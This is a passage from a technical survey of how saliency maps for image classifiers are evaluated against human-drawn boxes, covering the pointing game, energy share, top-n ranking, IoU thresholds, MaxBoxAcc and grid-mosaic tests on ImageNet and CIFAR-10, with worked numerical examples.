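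When an image has several boxes for the class, *How to Probe* (2025) merges them into one region, which can raise the share and the chance level but not lower them. It counts only positive values.

### The top-n rule

*Restricting the Flow* proposed the top-n rule in 2020 along with a new saliency method, Information Bottleneck Attribution. The method adds noise to an intermediate layer of the network and searches for the places where noise harms the prediction least. Places that must stay free of noise get high values.

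The paper compared the new method with ten others on the 11,849 validation images that have small boxes. A random ranking scored 0.167, which implies that these boxes cover about 17% of the image on average. The best version of the new method scored 0.620 on ResNet-50 and 0.593 on VGG-16. The best earlier methods scored 0.468 and 0.441, so the margin was 0.152 on both networks. With so many images, a lead this large is very unlikely to be noise.

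*Restricting the Flow* also tried the energy share and rejected it. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored best because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum. Under the top-n rule, the same gradient maps scored 0.259, the lowest of any method except the random ranking. The third row of the 4×4 table shows how this can happen. One extreme pixel in the box raises the energy share from 0.60 to 0.76 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

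A drawback of the top-n rule is that it uses only the order of the pixels. It gives a perfect score both to a map with values of 0.9 in the box and 0.1 outside and to one with 0.11 in the box and 0.10 outside, although the second is almost flat.

The rule also rewards maps that fill the box. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its head alone, the head takes up a quarter of the box, and the box covers 20% of the image. A perfectly correct map would have high values on the head and values near zero everywhere else. The head supplies the first quarter of the top $n$ pixels. The other three quarters come from the pixels near zero, whose order is arbitrary, and only about 16% of those are in the box. The expected score is

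$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.16 \approx 0.37$$

The same map would score a hit in the pointing game and have an energy share close to 1. A low top-n score can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the classifier uses only part of the object.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, reused the rule on more than 5,000 validation images with the same limit on box size. Their method scored 0.662 on ResNet-50, ahead of SmoothGrad at 0.541 and Grad-CAM at 0.512. They had fitted the method to the ImageNet validation images, including those used for scoring, but without using the boxes.

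On ResNet-50, *Restricting the Flow* gave two older methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, scores of 0.439 and 0.465, so the two papers disagree about which is better. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image, and its score depends on how much noise the researcher adds and how the result is processed. Scores for the same method on the same type of network differ by 0.10, which is two thirds of the 0.152 margin.

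### Signs, smoothing and upsampling

Many saliency methods produce negative values, so each paper needs a rule for handling them. Suppose one pixel outside the box in the 4×4 example has the value −3.0, and the rest of the map is unchanged.

| Treatment of negative values | Pointing game | Energy share | Top-n rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | Hit | 1.8 / (−0.1) = −18 | 4/4 |
| Set them to zero | Hit | 1.8 / 2.9 ≈ 0.62 | 4/4 |
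| Take absolute values | Miss | 1.8 / 5.9 ≈ 0.31 | 3/4 |

If signs are kept, positive and negative values cancel in the total, which makes the energy share meaningless. Setting negative values to zero solves this and leaves the peak unchanged as long as some value is positive. However, it can create ties for the top-$n$ rule, since if fewer than $n$ pixels are positive, the remaining places go to pixels from a large group tied at zero. Taking absolute values can change all three scores.

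How to treat negative values depends on what the sign means. In a method that divides the class score among the pixels, a negative value marks evidence against the class. Someone looking for the evidence for "goldfish" should leave it out, but someone looking for every pixel that mattered should count it. Absolute values make more sense for an input gradient, where the sign only shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. A black fish on white sand and a white fish on black sand could have opposite signs.

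Zhang and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over the colour channels, instead of taking the largest absolute value, made the pointing scores worse. *Restricting the Flow* reports top-n scores on ResNet-50 of 0.259 for a "gradient" map and 0.363 for a "saliency" map. If the names have their usual meanings, the main difference is that the saliency map ignores the gradient's sign, which raises the score by about 0.10.

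Both conventions for the energy share are still in use. *How to Probe* keeps only positive values, while *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that includes artificial images of simple shapes, uses absolute values. *XAI-Units* also adds a three-pixel border around each shape so that the score does not penalize a map for responding to the shape's edges.

Smoothing averages each pixel with its neighbours, which favours clusters of high values over isolated ones. Suppose the stray outside pixel has the value 1.2 and is in a corner of the 4×4 map away from the box. The pointing game result is a miss and the top-n score is 3/4. Replacing each 2×2 quarter of the map with its average gives 0.375 for the quarter with the stray pixel and 0.45 for the box, so the results become a hit and 4/4. The energy share stays at 0.44 because the averaging moves nothing across the edge of the box. Blurring across the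 edge pulls the share towards the chance level, since a map blurred without limit becomes flat.

Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient maps before scoring them, using a blur width of 2% of the image's longer side. They reported a slight improvement, which they attributed to the maps being sparse and noisy at the pixel level. Blurring only some maps may bias a comparison, though here it helped the competing methods.

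Upsampling has the largest effect on coarse maps. Jalwana and colleagues note that when a 7×7 map is stretched to 224×224 pixels, 99.9% of the values are interpolated. The interpolation method can decide the score. For example, a 32×32 box might be centered on the point where four cells of the 7×7 map meet, so that it covers a quarter of each. Those four cells have the value 1 and all the others 0.

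Copying each cell's value to all its pixels produces a bright square of 64×64 pixels. The box covers a quarter of that square, so the energy share is 25%. The top-n rule selects 1,024 of the 4,096 tied pixels, which gives 25% on average. The pointing game also scores 25% on average if ties are broken at random.

Bilinear interpolation, the more common method, places each cell's value at its centre and blends the values in between. The map then has the value 1 only in the square between the four centres, which is exactly the box, and fades to zero around it. The energy share is still 25%, but the pointing game now always scores a hit and the top-n rule gives 100%. The network and the saliency method are unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from the interpolation. The scores would have improved much less if the object had been in the middle of a single cell of the same map.

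### Four scores on two networks

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta show what happens when several rules are applied to the same maps. They scored 1,500 ImageNet images using two versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training. The other was a robust network, trained to keep its prediction when someone makes small changes to the pixels that are designed to fool it. They used four scores:

- **Localisation** takes all pixels with a positive value, however small, and computes their IoU with the box.
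- **Energy game** is the energy share, with positive values only.
- **Positive percentage** is the positive total inside the box divided by the total of absolute values inside the box.
- **Concentration** is higher when the values inside the box lie close to their own centre of mass. It has no fixed upper limit.

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) finds a slightly altered image that the network classifies differently, then averages the gradients along the path from that image to the original. The older Integrated Gradients method usually starts from a black image.

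| Network and method | Localisation | Energy game | Positive percentage | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, input gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.92 |
| Standard, SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 4.06 |
| Standard, Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.97 |
| Standard, BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 4.35 |
| Robust, input gradient | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| Robust, SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.23 |
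| Robust, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 4.37 |
| Robust, BIG | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 5.03 |

BIG has the highest score in every comparison except the energy game on the standard network, where SmoothGrad is ahead by 0.01. The paper does not give chance levels, which affect how to interpret several of these scores. If every pixel's sign were random, half of the pixels would be positive, and the localisation score would be $a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the fraction of the image that the box covers. For a box that covers half of the image, this is 0.33, the same as the input gradient's score. Boxes may cover up to 80% of an image, so an average of about half is plausible. In that case, the chance level of the energy game is also about 0.5, and the input gradient's 0.47 on the standard network is no better than the score of a flat map.

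The positive percentage of 0.50 is also what random signs would give. This score is calculated only from values inside the box, so a map with positive values everywhere would get a perfect 1.00, as would any map whose negative values had been set to zero. BIG's 0.87 means that its values on the object are mostly positive, but its values on the background could be just as positive.

The robust network raises the input gradient's energy share from 0.47 to 0.60 but leaves its localisation and positive percentage unchanged. The signs still look random, but more of the large values fall inside the box. Because the saliency method is the same, the increase probably reflects a real difference between the networks. Energy share therefore measures the classifier as well as the map, so two saliency methods can only be compared on the same network.

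### The same rules on newer networks

The comparisons above date from 2016 to 2021 and use convolutional networks. Their rankings of methods are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use their scoring rules. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the pointing game with ImageNet boxes on ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. Both are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them together. The paper's method, GradSkip, had the best pointing score on ViT-Base. It beat the best competing version of layer-wise relevance propagation by 41.37% on that network and by 31.28% on DeiT-Base. Two other methods, MUTEX and TIS, came close to GradSkip but needed far more computation. The paper also tested GradSkip on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, but could not use the pointing game there because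 that dataset, like CIFAR-10, has no boxes.

A transformer's map often has one value per patch, so hundreds of pixels may share its highest value. The rule for breaking ties and the interpolation method therefore matter more than they did for the pixel-level gradients of 2016, and a transformer's pointing score should be reported with both.

The other two rules are also still used, under new names. *Extremal Contours* (2025) reports "relevance mass accuracy", which is the energy share, and "relevance rank accuracy", which is the top-n rule. It uses 100 single-object ImageNet validation images. With so few, the standard error of an average score can be as high as 5 percentage points, so only large differences between methods would be detectable.

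## Turning the map into a box and measuring overlap

Another approach, older than the peak, share and ranking rules, turns the map into a box and measures how much it overlaps the box people drew. It comes from weakly supervised object localisation, the task of finding objects with a network that has learned only from image labels. That task requires finding the whole object, but a correct saliency map may cover only part of it.

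### From map to box

Papers differ in the details, but the procedure has five steps:

1. Rescale the map so that its highest value is 1. Some researchers divide every value by the largest (max normalisation). Others subtract the smallest value first, so that the map also starts at 0 (min-max normalisation).
2. Choose a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and keep the pixels with values of at least $\tau$.
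3. Group these pixels into connected regions, and keep either the largest region or all of them.
4. Draw the tightest upright box around what remains.
5. Compute the IoU of this box with each true box for the labelled class. The image is a hit if the best IoU is above 0.5.

The localisation error is the share of images that miss.

The choice of normalisation can greatly change the box. Suppose a map's values run from 0.25 to 1 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.2. With max normalisation, every pixel passes, so the box is the whole image. With min-max normalisation, 0.25 becomes 0 and 0.4 becomes 0.2, so only pixels with original values of at least 0.4 pass.

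The third step matters when the map has several bright areas. If the two plates of a barbell appear as separate regions above the threshold, a box around the largest region contains only one plate, while a box around all the regions contains the whole barbell. If the picture shows two goldfish, keeping one region is better, because a box around all the regions spans both fish and the water between them and may match neither true box.

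### Whether the classifier must also be right

The official ImageNet score tests classification and localisation together. Each of an algorithm's five guesses consists of a class $c_j$ and a box $b_j$. Russakovsky and colleagues define the error of guess $j$ as

$$d_j = \max\left( d(c_j, C),\ \min_k d(b_j, B_k) \right)$$

$C$ is the true label, the $B_k$ are the true boxes, and each $d$ on the right is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. A guess is correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps some instance of the object by more than half. For the top-5 localisation error, an image counts as correct if any of its five guesses is correct. The top-1 error allows only one guess.

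In the other version, the researcher computes the map for the labelled class, whatever the network predicted, and scores only the box.

The two versions give very different numbers. The best network of Zhou and colleagues, a modified GoogLeNet, had a top-1 localisation error of 56.4% with class activation maps. This includes the 35.0% of images that it misclassified, which count as errors wherever the box is. It placed the box correctly on about two thirds of the 65.0% that it classified correctly.

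Mixing classification and localisation can even reverse a comparison of saliency methods. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports a top-1 localisation error of 56.51% on VGG-16, slightly better than the 57.20% Zhou and colleagues reported for CAM. But CAM requires changing the network, which raises its classification error from 30.38% to 33.4%. On the images that each network classifies correctly, Grad-CAM's box is correct 62.5% of the time and CAM's 64.3%. Grad-CAM's lead therefore comes from the better classifier. This helps anyone who wants to keep the original network, but it does not show that Grad-CAM's maps fit objects better. The thresholds also differed, at 15% of the maximum for Grad-CAM and 20% for CAM.

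### From gradients to trained masks

Simonyan and colleagues entered boxes derived from input gradients in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They took the colours of the top 5% of pixels in the map as examples of the object, and those of the bottom 30% as examples of the background. GraphCut, a segmentation program, then used these colours to label every pixel as object or background, and they drew the box around the largest object region. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes. The group's entry from the year before was also trained on boxes but had a higher error of 50.0%.

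The colour step weakens this as a test of the saliency map, because it uses information from the photograph that may have played no part in the classification. If an orange fish swims in blue water, a map that highlights only its tail could still lead to a good box.

In *Look and Think Twice*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015) changed the network before computing the gradient. They gave each unit a gate with a value between 0 and 1, then adjusted the gates over 10 to 50 rounds to raise the score of a chosen class while keeping as few gates open as possible. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the resulting map for "zebra" mostly leaves out the elephant. However, the map describes a network with some units turned down, which is not quite the network that made the prediction.

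Zhou and colleagues dropped the colour step. They kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum and drew the box around the largest connected region. The top-5 error on the validation images was 43.0%, against 50.55% for gradients on the original GoogLeNet. On the test images it was 42.9%. They reduced this to 37.1% with the same maps by changing their five guesses to a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. AlexNet, an older network, had an error of 34.2% after training on boxes.

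Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a second network to produce the map. For each classifier, they rewarded small, smooth masks that kept the class probability high when only the masked region remained and made it low when that region was removed. They then gave the second network the true class and drew the box around everything above a threshold of 0.5. The localisation error was 39.8% for AlexNet, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet-50.

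They also compared methods on GoogLeNet. They took most of the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper, which had tried several ways of thresholding the maps.

| Method on GoogLeNet, true class given | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 57.8% |
| Class activation map | 48.1% |
| Centred box covering half the image (no network) | 46.3% |
| Mask (learned by optimisation) | 43.1% |
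| Guided Backpropagation | 42.0% |
| Input gradient | 41.7% |
| Excitation Backprop | 39.0% |
| Feedback gates (Cao and colleagues) | 38.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 36.9% |

Dabkowski and Gal compare their 36.7% error with 34.3% for a VGG network trained on boxes, but the VGG figure is a weak standard for full supervision. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the errors with the true class given come from a simplified test that used only one crop from the centre of each image. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) reports an error of 11.7% with the true class given, for a ResNet-101 trained on boxes and tested at several scales. The gap between the maps and full supervision was therefore about 25 percentage points, rather than the two suggested by the VGG figure.

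### What an overlap of one half rewards

A box around the whole image contains every object in it. If the true box covers a fraction $a$ of the image, the shared area is $a$ and the combined area is 1, so the IoU is $a$. The whole-image box succeeds whenever the object's box covers more than half the image. Dabkowski and Gal found a localisation error of 59.7% for the whole-image box, so it succeeds on about 40% of images without using any network.

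The centred box that covers half the image does even better, with 54% hits. Suppose the object's box has the same centre and proportions, and covers a fraction $a$ of the image. If it is smaller than the centred box, the IoU is $a / 0.5$, which is above one half when $a$ is above 0.25. If it is larger, the IoU is $0.5 / a$, which is above one half unless the object's box fills the whole image. The centred box therefore succeeds on almost any such object that covers more than a quarter of the image. Class activation maps and layer-wise relevance propagation both did worse in the table.

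If a classifier recognises dogs by the face alone, a correct map for it scores badly here, as it did under the top-n rule. Suppose the dog's box covers 50% of the image and the face covers 20%. The box derived from the map contains only the face, so the shared area is 20% of the image and the combined area is 50%. The IoU is 0.4, and the image counts as a miss.

A map that covered the face and just enough of the chest to reach 26% of the image would pass with an IoU of 0.52, although the chest played no part in the classification. If the dog's box covered 51% of the image instead of 50%, a flat map would pass too. A high localisation error is therefore as ambiguous as a low top-n score.

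### Cropping the image and classifying it again

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a second metric that does not punish small regions. It takes the box derived from the map, crops the image to that box, stretches the crop to the classifier's input size and classifies it again. If $a$ is now the crop's share of the image area, and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives the requested class on the crop, the score is

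$$s(a, p) = \log\left(\max(a,\ 0.05)\right) - \log(p)$$

A lower score is better. Halving the crop's area lowers the score by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if the probability stays the same. Because of the 0.05 floor, shrinking the crop below 5% of the image does not by itself lower the score further.

If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the dog's face alone, the face's score is $\log 0.2 - \log 0.9 \approx -1.50$. The whole dog, with a probability of 0.95, scores $\log 0.5 - \log 0.95 \approx -0.64$. The face scores better under this rule because it is enough for the classifier to recognize the dog.

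The averages for GoogLeNet on ImageNet were as follows:

| Source of the box | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |
| Centred box covering half the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Input gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Excitation Backprop | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| True boxes | 0% | 0.284 |

All the averages are positive, mainly because images that the classifier gets wrong weigh heavily. An image with $p = 0.001$ adds 6.9 to its score, while the smallest crop can subtract no more than 3.0. Area alone also explains much of the difference between rows. The centred box beats the whole image by 0.721, of which 0.693 is the logarithm of one half. The remaining 0.03 comes from the classifier being slightly more confident on the centre of the picture than on all of it.

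The crop score is closer to faithfulness than IoU is, because it depends on the classifier's output. But it tests whether a region is sufficient, not whether the classifier used it. In a photograph of two similar dogs, a crop around either one may be enough, even if the original prediction depended mostly on the dog on the left. Cropping also enlarges the object and changes its proportions, so the classifier receives a different image. Dabkowski and Gal trained their masks to be small and sufficient, so the metric favours their method over gradients, which are not trained for that purpose.

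The crop score doesn't require human boxes, so a researcher could compute it on CIFAR-10. Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking network for a CIFAR-10 classifier but showed only example maps. On a 32×32 image, the 5% floor corresponds to a crop of about 7×7 pixels, which the researcher would have to enlarge to 32×32.

### The threshold problem

IoU depends heavily on the threshold $\tau$. Suppose the map has a value of 1 on the dog's face, 0.15 on the rest of the dog's box and 0.02 on the background. With $\tau = 0.2$, only the face remains and the image is a miss. Taking the square root of every value leaves the face at 1 but raises the rest of the box to 0.39 and the background to 0.14. The same threshold now keeps the whole box and the IoU is 1, even though the square root doesn't change the ranking of the pixels or add any information.

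Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that several years of apparent progress had come partly from effects like this. Because CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, later researchers tried to spread the map out, for example by hiding parts of the training images so that the network had to learn from the rest. Reported top-1 localisation accuracy on ImageNet rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. But a flatter map gives a larger box at the same threshold, and researchers chose their thresholds differently. CAM used 0.2 and another method used 0.15. One group searched a grid of values, and another judged by looking at a few example pictures.

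To take the threshold out of the comparison, Choe and colleagues tried many values and kept the best result. Let $\text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta)$ be the share of images on which the box derived at threshold $\tau$ has an IoU of at least $\delta$ with a true box. Their score is

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_\tau \text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta)$$

with $\delta = 0.5$ and the true class given. The threshold is the same for all images, so the method cannot pick a convenient value for each picture. Applying the square root to every map no longer helps, because the best threshold simply moves to its own square root.

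*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, replaces this score with MaxBoxAccV2. The new score averages the results for $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using the best threshold for each. It also draws a box around every connected region, not only the largest, and uses the best match between any of these boxes and any true box. If the map for the dog highlights only the face at every threshold, its IoU of 0.4 passes only at $\delta$ = 0.3, so the image counts for a third of a point instead of none.

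### Little progress since CAM

Choe and colleagues also fixed the number of boxes each method could use for tuning. They took ten photographs per class, 10,000 in total, from ImageNetV2, a later collection made the same way as ImageNet. They drew 18,532 boxes on these and kept ImageNet's own validation images for the final test. For each method and network, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and selected the one that localised best on the tuning images.

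Two baselines help interpret the scores. The first is a smooth blob in the centre of every image and uses no network. The second, the few-shot baseline, trains a network on the 10,000 tuning images to predict directly which pixels are inside a box. The table gives averages over three networks.

| ImageNet, average of three networks | MaxBoxAcc | MaxBoxAccV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | 52.5% | 48.9% |
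| CAM | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Best later method | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3% | 65.6% |

The best later method beat CAM by 0.3 points under the first score, and a different one beat it by 0.2 under the second. The rest were level with CAM or worse. Much of the reported gain had therefore come from thresholds, unequal tuning, different training schedules and better classification rather than from better maps.

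These small differences depend on normalisation. The V2 results above use min-max normalisation. With max normalisation, CAM rose from 62.4% to 63.5%, and the method that had led it by 0.2 points fell 1.1 points behind. The two normalisations can give different results even when every threshold is tried, because min-max subtracts a different amount from each image's map.

The blob, which marks only the centre of the picture, is about 11 points below CAM on the first score, but it still gets more than four fifths as many hits. The few-shot baseline is about 3 points above CAM, and in the longer study it needed only three boxed images per class to overtake CAM. Choe and colleagues concluded that anyone who has a few boxes should probably train on them instead of using them for tuning.

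That advice is for people who want to find objects. A network trained on boxes scores higher even though it doesn't show what a classifier used to make its prediction, which is a reason to be cautious about using localisation to grade explanations.

Choe and colleagues also scored gradient-based saliency maps as localisers, but only on OpenImages, a separate photograph collection with segmentation masks. They measured average precision, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the highlighted pixels belongs to the object and how much of the object those pixels cover. CAM scored 60.5%, Integrated Gradients 57.5% and the input gradient 54.8%. SmoothGrad scored 44.4%, below the centred blob's 46.7%, even though they had blurred all the gradient maps to improve their scores.

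### Why some tuning on boxes seems unavoidable

Choe and colleagues justify their tuning set with the example of a duck. Suppose the map gives each patch of the image the probability that the picture shows a duck, judging by that patch alone. Because most photographs of ducks show a lot of water and few show the feet, the probability could be 0.9 for the head, 0.5 for water and 0.3 for the feet. No threshold would then keep the whole duck and leave out the water. A threshold of 0.6 keeps only the head, 0.4 keeps the head and the water, and 0.2 keeps all three.

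They prove that a threshold can separate object from background perfectly only if every part of the object is at least as strong evidence for the class as every part of the background. Labels alone do not guarantee this, so the missing information must come from another source, such as boxes or extra photographs of water without ducks. The argument also matters for saliency maps, because a map of the probabilities in the example cannot match the duck's outline even though those probabilities are correct by assumption.

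Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that tuning on boxes uses supervision that the task forbids. Someone with only labels could not select a model that way, so the published accuracy overstates what that person would get. Murtaza and colleagues also object to choosing the threshold on the test images, as MaxBoxAcc does. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) also objects to choosing the threshold this way.

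Their alternative is to tune on pseudo-boxes, which software draws on the tuning images. They tried three sources:

- **Selective Search** merges neighbouring areas that look alike and needs no training.
- **A region proposal network** has learned from other datasets to draw boxes around objects of any kind.
- **CLIP**, the model that matches images with text, produces a map for the class name, and the box goes around its largest bright region.

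Selective Search and the region proposal network generate many boxes per image. Murtaza and colleagues kept the highest-ranked fifth, discarded those that missed the peak of a class activation map, and chose the remaining box that a classifier scored highest. On ImageNet, the average IoU with the human boxes was 45% for Selective Search, 61% for the region proposal network and 64% for CLIP.

They then used the pseudo-boxes to choose both the model and the threshold, and evaluated the result against human-drawn boxes on the test images. The table compares this with other ways of choosing, for CAM on ResNet-50 and for SAT, a 2023 method that uses a vision transformer. Otsu's method, in the last row, sets a threshold for each map by splitting its values into two groups that are as uniform as possible.

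| How the model and threshold were chosen | CAM | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Human boxes, final choices on the test images | 64.1% | 70.1% |
| Human boxes on the tuning images only | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| CLIP pseudo-boxes | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Region-proposal pseudo-boxes | 62.9% | 64.8% |
| Selective Search pseudo-boxes | 45.9% | 57.1% |
| Classification accuracy and Otsu's threshold | 46.8% | 66.2% |

CLIP's boxes work almost as well as human ones. Selective Search fails, and for SAT even the region proposal network does worse than using no boxes. The first two rows are less than a point apart, so choosing on the test images inflates the ImageNet scores only slightly. CAM's large drop in the last row seems to come mostly from Otsu's threshold. Murtaza and colleagues report 61.5% in their supplement for a CAM model selected by classification accuracy, apparently with a threshold fitted to the human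 boxes.

The pseudo-boxes still rely partly on box supervision, since the region proposal network learned from boxes in other datasets. They also depend partly on class activation maps, so they are unsuitable as ground truth for grading such maps. Murtaza and colleagues use them only for tuning.

Tuning on boxes has another drawback for saliency research, whoever drew the boxes. It selects the classifier whose maps best fit the boxes, whereas an explanation is supposed to fit a given classifier. The selected network can localise objects well but classify them poorly. In the first study by Choe and colleagues, the VGG network selected for CAM on a dataset of 200 bird species classified only 26.8% of images correctly. Researchers comparing saliency methods should therefore fix the classifier first and tune only the threshold.

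Murtaza and colleagues also recommend reporting the plain average IoU, because a cutoff at 0.5 treats an IoU of 0.501 like a perfect match and one of 0.499 like a near-total miss. The two measures can rank methods differently. On ImageNet, the transformer method SCM had a higher MaxBoxAcc than an older method, NL-CCAM (61.8% against 60.6%), but a lower average IoU (54.6% against 55.0%). By either measure, the gain from CAM in 2016 to SAT in 2023 was about 5 or 6 points, and some of it may come from the change of network.

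While preparing the pseudo-boxes, Murtaza and colleagues checked how often the peak of a class activation map lay inside a human-drawn box. It did on 89% of the ImageNet test images, but boxes derived from such maps reach an overlap of one half on only about 64%. So on roughly a quarter of the images, the map's peak is on the object but its box has the wrong extent, as with the dog's face.

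## CIFAR-10 without boxes: image grids, planted patches and triggers

All the scoring rules so far compare a saliency map with a box or a mask, and CIFAR-10 comes with neither. Without boxes, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta could only compare maps with each other, which they did for 5,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. They measured the distance between the input gradient at each image and the gradient at the nearest altered image that the network classifies differently. The distance was about 60 on an ordinary network and about 1.2 on a robust one. The two maps therefore agree much better on the robust network, but their agreement doesn't show that either is correct.

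Other researchers have made their own ground truth, either by joining several images into a mosaic or by planting something in the images and controlling its role.

### Would boxes help at 32×32 pixels?

CIFAR-10 appears to have no public set of hand-drawn boxes. RIVAL10 uses CIFAR-10's classes, but its photographs come from ImageNet. The closest substitute is a set of segmentation masks that Kim, Seo and colleagues made for 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019). They used the masks to add up the saliency that each map assigned to the background. Their own method, Rectified Gradient, which discards weak signals at every layer of the backward pass, assigned the least.

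*Statistical Attention Localization (SAL)* (Yang, Magoulianitis and colleagues, 2022) generates boxes automatically. The software classifies small windows of the image and places a 19×19-pixel square where its classification confidence is highest. A second classifier is trained to distinguish pixels inside these squares from pixels outside them. The final box is the smallest rectangle that contains all the pixels this classifier labels as inside. The software enlarges the box if its longer side is under 16 pixels.

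They judged the boxes by eye and by classifying the cropped regions, but did not compare them with hand-drawn boxes. Cropping lowered cat-versus-dog accuracy from 79.1% to 77.9%. They attributed the drop to CIFAR-10 images already being focused on the object. Using these boxes as ground truth would also be circular, because their position depends on where a classifier is confident.

Even good boxes would be of limited use. A 28×28-pixel object covers 784 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so a uniform map has an energy share of 0.77 and a perfect map scores only 0.23 higher. A rule that excluded objects covering more than half the image would remove every square object wider than 22 pixels.

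Small errors in drawing a box also matter more on CIFAR-10. The table compares a 20×20 object in a CIFAR-10 image with the same object at seven times the width and height in a 224×224 image.

| Error in the drawn box | IoU with the true box, 20×20 object | IoU with the true box, 140×140 object |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel too far right and one too low | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| One-pixel margin all round | 0.83 | 0.97 |
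| Two-pixel margin all round | 0.69 | 0.95 |

In a tiny image, the edge of an object often runs through a pixel, so two careful people could easily draw boxes that differ by one pixel. That difference alone would lower a map's IoU by more than the gap between many of the methods compared on ImageNet.

### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game replaces the outline of an object with the border between two images. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, credit it to a 2021 paper by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. It has four steps:

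1. Collect images that the classifier labels correctly with a probability of at least 0.99.
2. Choose $n^2$ of them at random, all from different classes, and arrange them in an $n \times n$ mosaic.
3. Feed the whole mosaic to the classifier. A convolutional network can handle the larger input because it applies the same filters at every position.
4. For each class in the mosaic, compute the saliency map and find the share of its positive total that lies in that class's cell.

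This score is the energy share with a cell as the box and negative values set to zero. If the positive values in the four cells of a 2×2 mosaic add up to 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the class is in the first cell, the score is 0.6. Rao and colleagues give a map with no positive values a score of 0.

Every cell covers the same fraction of the mosaic, so the chance level is 0.25 for a 2×2 mosaic and 0.11 for a 3×3 mosaic. This removes the variation in box size that made energy shares on ImageNet hard to compare. Scores on the two mosaic sizes are still not comparable, because a map that is twice as strong in the correct cell as elsewhere scores 0.40 on a 2×2 mosaic and 0.20 on a 3×3 mosaic.

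The game is also useful for detecting maps that ignore the class. An edge detector produces the same output for all four classes in a 2×2 mosaic, so its four scores add up to 1 and average 0.25, however accurately it outlines the objects. The same edge detector could score well against ordinary boxes.

The game assumes that all the evidence for a class is in that class's cell. It doesn't assume that the classifier uses the object itself. If a classifier recognises ships by the water, a map that highlights the water is still inside the ship's cell and gets a full score.

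The 0.99 limit makes this more plausible, because the classifier confidently assigns the other images to other classes. But an image with a high probability for one class can still contain evidence for another. Suppose a picture of a dog gets a score of 10 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.993, so the picture qualifies, even though the network finds much more evidence in it for "cat" than for "truck".

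Similar classes are hard to avoid in CIFAR-10 mosaics. Yang and colleagues list the four hardest pairs as cat and dog, airplane and ship, automobile and truck, and deer and horse. A 3×3 mosaic leaves out one of the ten classes, so it contains at least three of these pairs. Of the 210 possible sets of four classes for a 2×2 mosaic, 106 contain at least one pair.

Rao and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using an ImageNet mosaic with different kinds of dog in opposite corners. The network's score for one dog depends partly on features of the other, and an occlusion map highlights both. The map is marked down for highlighting the second dog, although it may correctly show what the network uses.

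### DiFull and DiPart

To settle such cases, Rao and colleagues changed the network so that they know which pixels cannot matter. Write $h_c(p)$ for the score that the network computes for class $c$ at position $p$ of its final feature map. For an ordinary mosaic, the network averages these scores over the set $P$ of all positions:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} h_c(p)$$

In DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", each image goes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell $i$ has its own class score, computed only from its own positions $P_i$:

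$$S_c^{(i)} = \frac{1}{|P_i|} \sum_{p \in P_i} h_c(p)$$

Changing a pixel in another cell now has no effect on $S_c^{(i)}$, so any importance the map assigns to that pixel is an error. Blacking out the other cells would not guarantee this, because a blank patch can still influence a network through its shape or position, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* explains.

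DiPart, or "partially disconnected", keeps the separate class scores but sends the whole mosaic through the convolutional layers together. The value at each position depends on a surrounding area of the input, so pixels across a border also influence positions near it. This is closer to how an ordinary network works, but the guarantee no longer holds near the borders.

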